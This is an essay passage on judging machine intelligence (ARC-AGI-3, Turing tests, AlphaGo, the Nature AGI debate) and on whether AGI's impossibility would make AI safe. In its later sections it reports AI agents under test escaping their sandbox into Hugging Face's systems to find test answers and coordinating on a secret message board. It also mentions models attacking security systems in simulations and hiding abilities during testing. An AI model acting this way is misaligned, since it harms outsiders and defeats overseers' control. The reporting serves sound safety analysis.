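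Two recent proposals extend the idea to very different kinds of system. *A Matter of Time* (2026) scores a system by dividing the skill it gains by the data, energy, development and time required, then multiplying the result by a measure of how well it keeps itself going. This suits living things, but adding up such different inputs requires a common unit, and the choice of unit will affect the ranking.

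*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) divides the useful structure that a system gains, in bits, by the energy it uses up while learning. To compare systems at different temperatures, it multiplies the result by *kT* ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a system that gained one bit per joule would have an efficiency of 3 × 10⁻²¹. A trained system that has stopped learning would have an efficiency of zero, so the proposal includes a separate measure of the intelligence it already has. Energy means the same thing for a brain, a chip or an alien, but what is useful can differ between them, and someone still has to decide which structure counts.

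### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, applies Chollet's idea to interactive games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and gets no instructions, so it has to discover what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels build on earlier ones. To reward efficient learning, the foundation compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human benchmark and squares the ratio, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the benchmark gets a quarter of the credit. A low score can therefore mean that a system got stuck or that it finished but took many more actions than the benchmark.

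People can solve every game, though this doesn't mean that any one person has solved them all. The best AI scores rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The March score comes from a revised version of the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. The other scores come from the foundation's announcements, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation published both of Astra's scores on 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing the model.

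A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the state of the game to the model, sends back the model's actions and manages the model's memory. Memory management matters in a long game because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to select what to keep. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, while the other uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed.

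The same model got both of Astra's scores, which differ by 37 percentage points, so the test must be measuring the model and its software together. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models, but 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable support. As with Dettmers's small coding model, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that an ability is missing. An examiner could misjudge a very unfamiliar machine by giving it problems in a form it can't use well.

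Better software might also explain part of the 99.9% score. In Chollet's terms, help that designers add for a particular kind of game is built-in knowledge and should count against the system. To interpret the score, researchers therefore need to know how much the same features help with tasks nothing like ARC's games. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the benchmark, while the foundation says it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

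Even a perfect score would leave part of Chollet's definition untested. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a system takes in the game but not the experience it gained in training, which for a large language model includes more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Astra's result shows that, after all this training, it can learn an unfamiliar game in about as few actions as a person. The result doesn't resolve Bach's complaint that a truly intelligent machine would have needed to read far less.

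## How well do people judge machine intelligence in practice?

Most people judge a machine by talking to it, watching what it does or reading about it, and will never run a benchmark. Experiments show that people sometimes mistake a simple program for a person, and sometimes miss an ability because it takes an unfamiliar form.

### Turing tests with language models

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's imitation game with 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 members of an online research panel. In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After up to five minutes, the interrogator had to say which was the person. An interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the AI for the person half the time.

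Three of the AI systems were language models: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows handwritten rules. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some background information, such as recent news. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 or Llama the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators chose each system over the real person, across 1,023 games.

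| System | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

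A machine can beat real people at seeming human because interrogators can only compare each candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a model can fit their idea of a person better than a particular person does. The people in the experiment also had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

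These results show that some language models can pass for a person in a short typed conversation. A few tricks aren't enough to do this, because the model has to seem more human than a real person answering the same interrogator. The ability is also useful for fraud.

But the results are poor evidence about intelligence. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a persona, although the model was the same. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can translate between languages and write computer programs, while ELIZA mostly turns people's statements back into questions. The interrogators' methods help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators were more often right when they judged a candidate to be human because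 it did *not* know something that any AI should know. In the UC San Diego press release *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

Segersven and Henttonen (2026) later extended the result to Finnish in *Cultural Competence in Context*. They predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail the test because its training data would contain relatively little Finnish, especially the colloquial kind. Judges asked at least three questions, with no time limit, and saw a person's answer and the model's answer side by side. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Those who relied on language did worst. They often took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, but the model could write colloquially too.

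Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing because their judges did not do significantly better than chance. With only 33 games, this is a lenient standard. Judges who could spot the human 60% of the time would still get 17 or fewer right in about one experiment in five. That rate is plausible, because *Who are you?* (2026) reports a similar one from a much larger experiment with earlier models. More than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with either a person or a chatbot, and those paired with a chatbot recognised it 60% of the time.

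Bergen said the models in his study could appear human but might be less able to work out what that would take. In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and had it write its own instructions, to which they added only a limit on length. So at least one newer model needed little help in deciding how to seem human.

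An imitator can also do well on some topics and badly on others. In an earlier test among rock climbers, Segersven and a colleague found that a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The judges were using knowledge that outsiders lack, so how well people detect a machine depends partly on what they know about the subject.

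### The AI effect

People can also deny machines credit for intelligence. Pamela McCorduck, author of the AI history *Machines Who Think* (1979), observed that whenever someone made a computer do something new, such as play good draughts, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. This tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it is called the *AI effect*.

In *The AI Effect* (2023), the psychologists Santoro and Monin tested whether reading about AI changes which attributes people consider essential to being human. They first asked people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. People thought AI came close to humans on some, such as using logic and language, but fell far behind on others, such as having a personality or morality. About 800 people then took part in the main experiment, according to Stanford GSB, the business school where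 Monin works. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable abilities of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that machines seemed to lack.

The five studies had 5,111 participants in total, so the effect is probably real, but it isn't quite the one McCorduck described. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being *human*, and people can give morality more weight after reading about AI without denying that a machine can reason. The change may not even be a bias. If "essential to being human" means "what sets humans apart", then learning that machines can use logic is a good reason to give more weight to something else. Similarly, astronomers could no longer identify Saturn as the planet with rings after they found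 rings around Uranus in 1977.

Chess is a clearer example of people changing their minds about intelligence itself. Many early researchers expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the best human players. But Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by examining up to 200 million positions per second, and most people concluded that chess had been a bad test of general intelligence. They were right, because skill at chess did not bring the other abilities that researchers had expected to come with it.

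Changing the standard is therefore reasonable when a machine's success shows that the old test did not measure what people thought it did. Critics are also easier to trust if they objected to the test before any machine passed it, as French did with the Turing test in 1990. The change looks more like bias if the only thing wrong with the old test is that a machine passed it, or if most people would fail the new one. Sceptics can guard against this bias by saying in advance what a machine would have to do to change their minds.

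### Anthropocentric bias

A machine can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the common mistake of assuming that a model which fails a test always lacks the ability the test was designed to measure. The wording of a question or the required form of the answer can make a language model do badly on a test despite having the ability, just as nerves can make a student do badly in an exam despite understanding the subject.

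Psychologists make a related distinction between *competence*, an underlying ability, and *performance*, how someone uses that ability on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, applies this distinction to false-belief tests. In a typical test, Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben moves them to a shelf. To say correctly where Anna will look for them, a child or a model has to take account of her false belief that the keys are still in the drawer.

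A *base model* has learned to continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions. If an examiner tells it to reply only with "A" or "B", it may carry on the story or write another question, and the examiner will mark it wrong. The examiner could instead measure the probability the model assigns to each continuation. If it gives "Anna looks in the drawer" a much higher probability than "Anna looks on the shelf", and does this across many such stories, it has the relevant competence on at least this kind of problem and failed the original test because of the answer format.

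Researchers sometimes disagree about which method is fair. Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models whether various sentences were grammatical. The models did little better than chance and often changed their answers. Jennifer Hu and colleagues re-evaluated the models by comparing the probabilities the models gave to each sentence in pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are missing" and "The keys to the cabinet is missing". They concluded that the models agreed with people on important constructions. In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that this method holds people and models to different standards, and so overestimates the models.

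I think both methods are legitimate. Comparing probabilities shows whether a model has learned the pattern, while asking for a judgement shows whether it can use that knowledge to answer a question about grammar. Young children, similarly, can speak grammatically before they can say what is wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. A proofreader has to make such judgements, so a model that gets them wrong lacks an ability the job requires, even if it has learned the pattern.

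Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, *mechanistic chauvinism*, which is the refusal to count a machine's ability as real because the machine does not use a human method. An example would be saying that a calculator can't really add because it doesn't carry digits the way children learn to.

Some tests also assume that people perform better than they do, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls *anthropofabulation*. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, a researcher might require near-perfect grammar from a model but dismiss people's errors as slips. The simplest remedy is to give people the same test under the same conditions.

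### Go and chess

When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, move 37 of the second game astonished the professional players commentating. AlphaGo placed a stone farther from the edge of the board than players normally would at that stage, and some of the commentators at first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated that a human player would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now regard the move as one of the most famous ever played.

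The commentators misjudged the move because it was so unlike a good human one. They corrected themselves within hours, since Go has a clear winner and experts could study the position afterwards. Where results take decades or people disagree about what counts as success, a strange but excellent decision could look like a mistake for much longer.

People have also learned from programs like AlphaGo. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning. Play improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position. Because a program judged the moves, some of the improvement might only show that people had started to play more like programs. But those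 programs beat every human player, so playing more like them is probably better in most positions.

Copying a good move doesn't require understanding it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, later published in a journal in 2025, tried to teach people the ideas behind a machine's moves. They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by self-play. The experiment had several stages:

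1. The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to ideas about how to play.
2. They kept ideas that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples.
3. For each idea, they found chess positions in which it strongly affected AlphaZero's choice of move.
4. Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried a new set of positions based on the same ideas.

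All four improved. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may encode chess knowledge that people don't have but can grasp.

The experiment is a good counterexample to the idea that people can never learn how an alien intelligence thinks. But it involved only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also chose ideas that another program could learn from examples, so they may have left out the ones that people would find hardest. AlphaZero also plays a game that grandmasters have studied all their lives, and people would probably find it harder to learn from a machine that worked on something completely unfamiliar.

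### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes confirm that a machine is right before anyone has followed its reasoning. Proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language in which a small, well-tested program checks every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from its premises, however strange the proof looks. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but this is usually much easier than reading the proof.

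OpenAI used this method for *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results it released in August 2026 that includes solutions to two of Erdős's problems. The company says that an AI system produced the mathematical arguments, while its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

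A computer can confirm that a proof is correct on the day it appears, so at least this sign of ability does not depend on whether the model thinks as people do. Mathematicians must judge whether the theorems are interesting. They will need a long time to read 722 manuscripts, and may find that some of the theorems are minor or already known.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that machines have already reached general intelligence and that people are refusing to admit it. The article appeared as a comment in the journal Nature in February 2026. Its four authors, two of them philosophers, work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Their argument is roughly as follows:

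1. A system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. We judge whether other people are intelligent by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines in the same way.
4. By this standard, the best language models already provide better evidence of general intelligence than most people do.
5. So if individual people have general intelligence, these models have it too.

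To support the fourth step, Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence. According to Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, the lowest level is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in international olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think current models have reached the first two levels and that nobody should require the third.

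They also reject several common requirements for intelligence. They say a machine doesn't need a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it could only talk to us by radio. They say it doesn't need goals of its own either, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. It also doesn't need to learn quickly, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. They think sceptics who keep predicting failure just beyond what machines can now do show "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism", a phrase quoted in the online notes *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026).

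Philosophers soon replied in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric when critics require physical skills. An alien who contacted us by radio might be intelligent without being able to do most of what people do. Chen and colleagues could avoid the inconsistency by explicitly excluding physical tasks from their definition, as the Forecasting Research Institute does.

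Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, disputes the third step, arguing that the source of a performance is relevant evidence. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more carefully if they learn that someone has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, he thinks we can infer intelligence from a person's good answers because we know the person is like us, but the same answers from a computer are weaker evidence. His argument is right if intelligence means doing things roughly the way people do. It matters less if the question is what the machine can do, because an examiner can test that with new problems whose answers the machine can't have memorised.

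Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature. He writes that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but people know how language models work because they designed them to predict tokens. In his view, this mechanism is enough to explain a model's behaviour, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to the model. He accepts that AGI is possible in principle, but says that to establish it, someone would have to show that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

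This standard is too strict, because it would imply that people were not intelligent if scientists one day explained everything people do in terms of neurons. Explaining how something works does not usually show that it lacks an ability. Knowing how an engine burns fuel, for example, is no reason to deny that the car can move. "Predicting tokens" also describes what a model is trained to do, but does not explain how the trained model works out which token should come next in a difficult proof.

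Other critics argue that Chen and colleagues give models too much credit for test results. Marcus says in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that Chen and colleagues confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. The piece is a longer version of a letter to Nature that he wrote with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In the abstract of their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, the three accept that language models have sometimes solved open problems in mathematics, but deny that this amounts to general intelligence.

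This objection had some experimental support at the time. A month after the article appeared, the best models still scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. People therefore had a better reason than prejudice to doubt that models could do almost everything humans can. Models have since closed much of the gap with humans on that benchmark, so critics would now need other examples.

The philosopher Feser (2026) raises a more basic objection in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, arguing that nobody can show that AI is intelligent without first making clear what intelligence is. He accuses Chen and colleagues of assuming what they need to prove. A better score on ARC-AGI-3 would not answer this objection. But a definition based only on performance would let people settle whether AGI exists, even if Feser then refused to call it intelligent.

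### How the evidence bears on unrecognisability

The experiments and games mostly concern the claim that people would *tend* not to notice a machine's intelligence, and they partly support it. Examiners do mistake formatting problems for missing abilities, and experts did take a brilliant move for a blunder. Someone discovered each of these mistakes, usually by using a better test or waiting for the result. But we don't hear about mistakes that nobody discovers, so these examples can't show how many abilities people have missed.

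The argument in Nature is partly about language, since Chen, Maudlin and Vannacci could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree over whether to call it intelligent. Marcus objects instead that the models can't do enough.

None of this evidence supports the claim that no test could ever reveal a machine's intelligence, since researchers can report only the intelligence they detect. Many people are ready to recognise AGI in the ordinary sense, including the roughly one-fifth of researchers in the Cybernews poll who think it already exists.

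## Would either claim, if true, make AI safe?

Some people who think AGI is impossible conclude that AI is nothing to fear. Landgrebe and Smith gave both editions of their book the subtitle *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. In the first edition's foreword, they quote Elon Musk's warning that AI could become "an immortal dictator from which we would never escape", and answer, "Relax. Machines will not rule the world."

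Their target is the *Singularity*, a supposed point after which machines design ever more intelligent machines and people can no longer control or reverse the process. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. A Singularity requires an AI that can engineer a machine more intelligent than itself.
2. At least at first, this AI would need people's help, so it would have to persuade them to work with it on a series of very complex goals.
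3. Only an AGI could achieve such goals.
4. AGI is impossible.
5. Therefore, the Singularity is impossible.

The third step is doubtful, because a machine might be able to persuade people and design software while lacking the other abilities that make up AGI. But even if the argument works, it rules out only one kind of catastrophe. To conclude that people can have AI "without fear", Landgrebe and Smith must also assume that only a machine with general, human-like intelligence could do great harm.

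Two of the experts they quote in support give reasons to doubt this premise. The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the more plausible dangers come from software that is not "smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc" on human institutions. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, says that AI has no moral sense and will not have one in the foreseeable future.

Pinker reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, doubts that the concept of general intelligence is "even coherent" and calls the threat of AI subjugating people, whether deliberately or by accident, "chimerical". Most of his reasons are about motives and control:

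- Intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. People want to dominate their rivals because natural selection is competitive, and engineers don't have to build machines that way.
- Without human cooperation, an AI could not build the chips, power supplies and robots it would need.
- People clever enough to build an extremely powerful AI would not hand over control without testing it, and an AI that clever would not blunder by misunderstanding its instructions.

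If these reasons are good, they apply even if AGI is possible. If they are bad, the impossibility of AGI doesn't repair them.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" among 13 technical reasons people give for not worrying about AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, observes that people who make this objection typically agree that a superintelligence could be harmful if it existed, so their confidence depends heavily on being right that it is impossible. His survey is useful but not neutral, since he is among the most pessimistic researchers in the field and compares some sceptics to people who deny climate change.

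### Harm without general intelligence

The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century without any intelligence. Yampolskiy doubts that people could always switch off a harmful AI, since even computer viruses, which are very simple programs, are hard to get rid of. He also argues that an AI without a body could still hurt people, because a program with internet access can hire workers, spend digital money and operate connected machines.

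He thinks the strongest argument against complacency is that somebody might build a dangerous AI on purpose. In describing Landgrebe and Smith's book, the publisher denies that AI could be intrinsically "evil" or "will" a takeover of society. Even if true, that gives no protection against a malicious person, who only needs the machine to be effective.

A defender of the missing premise could answer that computer viruses do limited damage because people study them and adapt, and that only a general intelligence could outwit everyone at once. A machine takeover may require that kind of intelligence. But many serious harms fall well short of a takeover, and a machine that can't write a good novel or comfort a child might still be able to shut down hospitals or a power grid.

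How reassuring it would be if AGI were impossible also depends on how people define AGI. A more demanding definition makes it easier to argue that nobody can build AGI, but it also means that a machine can be more capable without meeting the definition. Even if Lucas were right about Gödel's theorems, for example, computers would be no less able to attack a bank.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety rules mostly depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" level for cyber attack. As OpenAI explained in August 2026, a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

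- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Neither condition mentions general intelligence, understanding or consciousness. Similarly, the framework's thresholds for biological weapons are based on how much a model could help someone make them.

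On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It had also scored 100% on a published test of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI was worried that the test material might have been in the model's training data, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unreported flaws. This is better evidence of ability than the perfect score, because the model couldn't have memorised those two flaws from its training data.

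These are OpenAI's findings about its own product, and a company can gain from making a model seem powerful. But the designation also has drawbacks for OpenAI, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

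Reaching the Critical level doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to release Astra two days later. When the company tested attempts to trick its models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate monitoring software, partly because of the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse. These precautions would be just as necessary if someone proved that AGI is impossible.

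### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured how well agents could exploit software flaws. According to Fortune (2026), the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, agreed that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

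Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the analysis is mainly about the secret message board the agents used to work together. OpenAI had asked the groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis doesn't cover how the behaviour first developed.

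The agents in the incident showed no sign of wanting to dominate anyone, as Pinker would expect. But he relied on testing to keep people safe from a powerful system, and these agents did their damage during a test. They were also capable enough to break into a company, yet they did something nobody had asked for. This need not have been a misunderstanding, since a system can accurately represent what people want and still pursue a high score because its training rewarded high scores.

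OpenAI later simulated the situation to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests. Astra, which had no part in the July incident, never tried. So a more capable model isn't always worse behaved, at least in one kind of test that its maker designed.

The break-in shows that AI agents can harm outsiders without malice, even if nobody has decided whether the agents are AGI. It was not a catastrophe, though, and it doesn't show how large such harm could become. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used at the time for released products would have prevented the break-in.

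### Denning's fear of unintelligent machines

Denning thinks computers can never reach human-level intelligence because they can't acquire tacit knowledge. But in the publisher's announcement of his book, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he predicts that networks of AI agents will develop a machine intelligence below the human level that can still cause "severe problems for humans". He considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

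He fears AI for the same reason he doubts AGI. People leave much unsaid when they give instructions, and rely on others to fill it in. If machines can't learn what people leave unsaid, they may follow the words of an instruction in ways nobody intended, and it may be impossible to make them reliably do what we mean. He thinks machines' own tacit knowledge will be just as inaccessible to us, so he calls people and machines "aliens across an uncrossable divide". He therefore accepts versions of both claims, that AGI is impossible and that machine intelligence is too alien for us to understand, and concludes that AI is dangerous.

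Denning may exaggerate the divide, since language models learn many unspoken conventions from examples. The agents at Hugging Face are also an imperfect example of his fear. They did form a network and do something harmful, but CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the cause was a failure of alignment as much as of security. *Alignment* means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and it can fail even if the system knows those goals. Still, if Denning is right that machines can't learn tacit knowledge, the danger he describes gets worse.

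Landgrebe and Smith's argument is also a poor reason not to fear AI. They say nobody can reliably predict the behaviour of a complex system such as the stock market. Thousands of AI agents dealing with people, companies and each other would probably form another such system, so by their reasoning nobody could reliably predict what the agents would do.

### The arithmetic of doubt

Many people think AGI may be impossible but aren't certain. The median estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is an 80% chance that AGI arrives. If that is right, and leaving aside other dangers from AI for now, the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fifth. For example, if AGI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrived, the overall risk would be 8%.

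Experts disagree much more about the danger itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Moderate doubt about whether AGI is possible can't account for a gap that wide. The survey found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were also the least worried. The paper suggests that ignorance may make people complacent, but worry could also lead people to read more about safety.

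For doubt about AGI to make the risk negligible, it has to be close to certainty. Suppose "negligible" means less than 1 in 10,000. (If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, even a risk of 1 in 10,000 would equal 800,000 deaths on average.) If *q* is the probability that AGI never arrives, the requirement is:

(1 − q) × c < 1/10,000

The table shows how large *q* has to be for different values of *c*.

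| Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives (*c*) | Risk if AGI has an 80% chance | Certainty needed that AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 90% |

Someone who thinks AGI would almost certainly be harmless can stop worrying if they have modest doubts about whether it is possible, but someone who puts *c* at 10% can do so only if they are 99.9% sure that it will never arrive.

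It is hard to be that sure on the basis of a disputed philosophical argument. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that Landgrebe and Smith's argument is sound, and would otherwise accept the panel's 80% chance of AGI. The reader's overall estimate should then be 10% × 80%, or 8%. With *c* at 10%, the risk is 0.8%, which is a tenth of what the panel's figure implies but still 80 times the limit in the example.

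Yampolskiy makes a more extreme version of this argument, saying that the mathematics counts against scepticism if even the tiniest probability of superintelligence is "multiplied by the infinite value of the Universe". But any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite. The same reasoning would therefore make every far-fetched danger infinitely important, including the danger that too much caution stops people from building something infinitely valuable. The finite calculation doesn't have this problem, and people who think *c* is tiny can use it to explain why they aren't worried.

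The calculation so far leaves out harm from AI that falls short of AGI. If *d* is the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe in a world where AGI never arrives, the total risk is:

(1 − q) × c + q × d

If *q* is 99.9%, *c* is 10% and *d* is 1%, the first part is 0.01% and the second is almost 1%. Nearly all the risk then comes from machines that are not AGI, and further proof that AGI is impossible would not reduce that risk. Nobody has a reliable estimate of *d*, but people who conclude that AI is safe because AGI is impossible are assuming that *d* is zero.

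### Capabilities that nobody notices

If people can't recognise machine intelligence, AI becomes more dangerous, because safeguards that depend on a model's capability take effect only when someone detects that capability. For example, a company might restrict any model that scores above 80% on a test of a dangerous skill. But a score can depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the test, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show, so a dangerous model might score below the limit and go unrestricted.

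Companies can reduce this danger by acting before they are sure. In August 2026, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it paused some training while it strengthened its controls. Under this approach, companies will sometimes restrict models that turn out to be harmless.

Noticing a capability doesn't make AI safe if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour began more than two months before the Hugging Face breach. People could understand the signs afterwards, so the incident supports the modest claim that people tend to overlook what machines can do, not the claim that no test could reveal it.

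A machine whose intelligence no test could detect would be harmless if, like the white cube in Shanahan's story, it never affected anything outside itself. But one that caused harm in ways that looked like accidents, or that hid an ability during testing, could be very dangerous.

If a safeguard is based on a system's capabilities, it matters little whether people agree to call the system intelligent. But a law or contract that applied only to "AGI" could fail to cover a dangerous system. A leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. A safety rule that used this definition would not cover a dangerous model that lost money.

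### Hanna and Bender on present harms

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender cite the $100 billion definition, among others, as evidence that the term AGI serves the people who use it. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that the term doesn't refer to any particular technology that is about to appear, and that its vagueness helps executives attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability.

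Hanna and Bender say talk of AGI encourages people to believe that a program that predicts words will soon solve large social problems. They mention Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who said people needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. In their view, such talk also gives leaders an excuse to neglect present needs, since a coming age of abundance would make wages and public services less important. They think people who fear AGI contribute to the same myth as those who look forward to it, because both treat its arrival as the most important issue. They also say promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed.

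Hanna and Bender don't infer that AI is safe. They think companies are using it to do harm now, and that worrying about a future superintelligence makes that harm harder to stop. In Yampolskiy's survey, their argument belongs with the objections about priorities, under "Short Term AI Concerns over AGI Safety".

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply to this kind of argument in a later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*. They say that nobody has to choose between present and future dangers, and that attention to one danger of AI makes people more alert to others. They also quote the argument that starting work on the dangers early does little harm if they are easy to avoid, but starting late does a lot of harm if they are hard to avoid.

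Some measures serve both purposes. Better isolation of test systems, outside inspections and legal liability for damage would all have been relevant at Hugging Face, whatever anyone thinks about AGI. But they would do little about low wages or biased decisions on welfare claims, and legislators have limited time. Whether attention to distant risks increases or reduces attention to present ones is an empirical question, but Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy mostly argue from plausibility.

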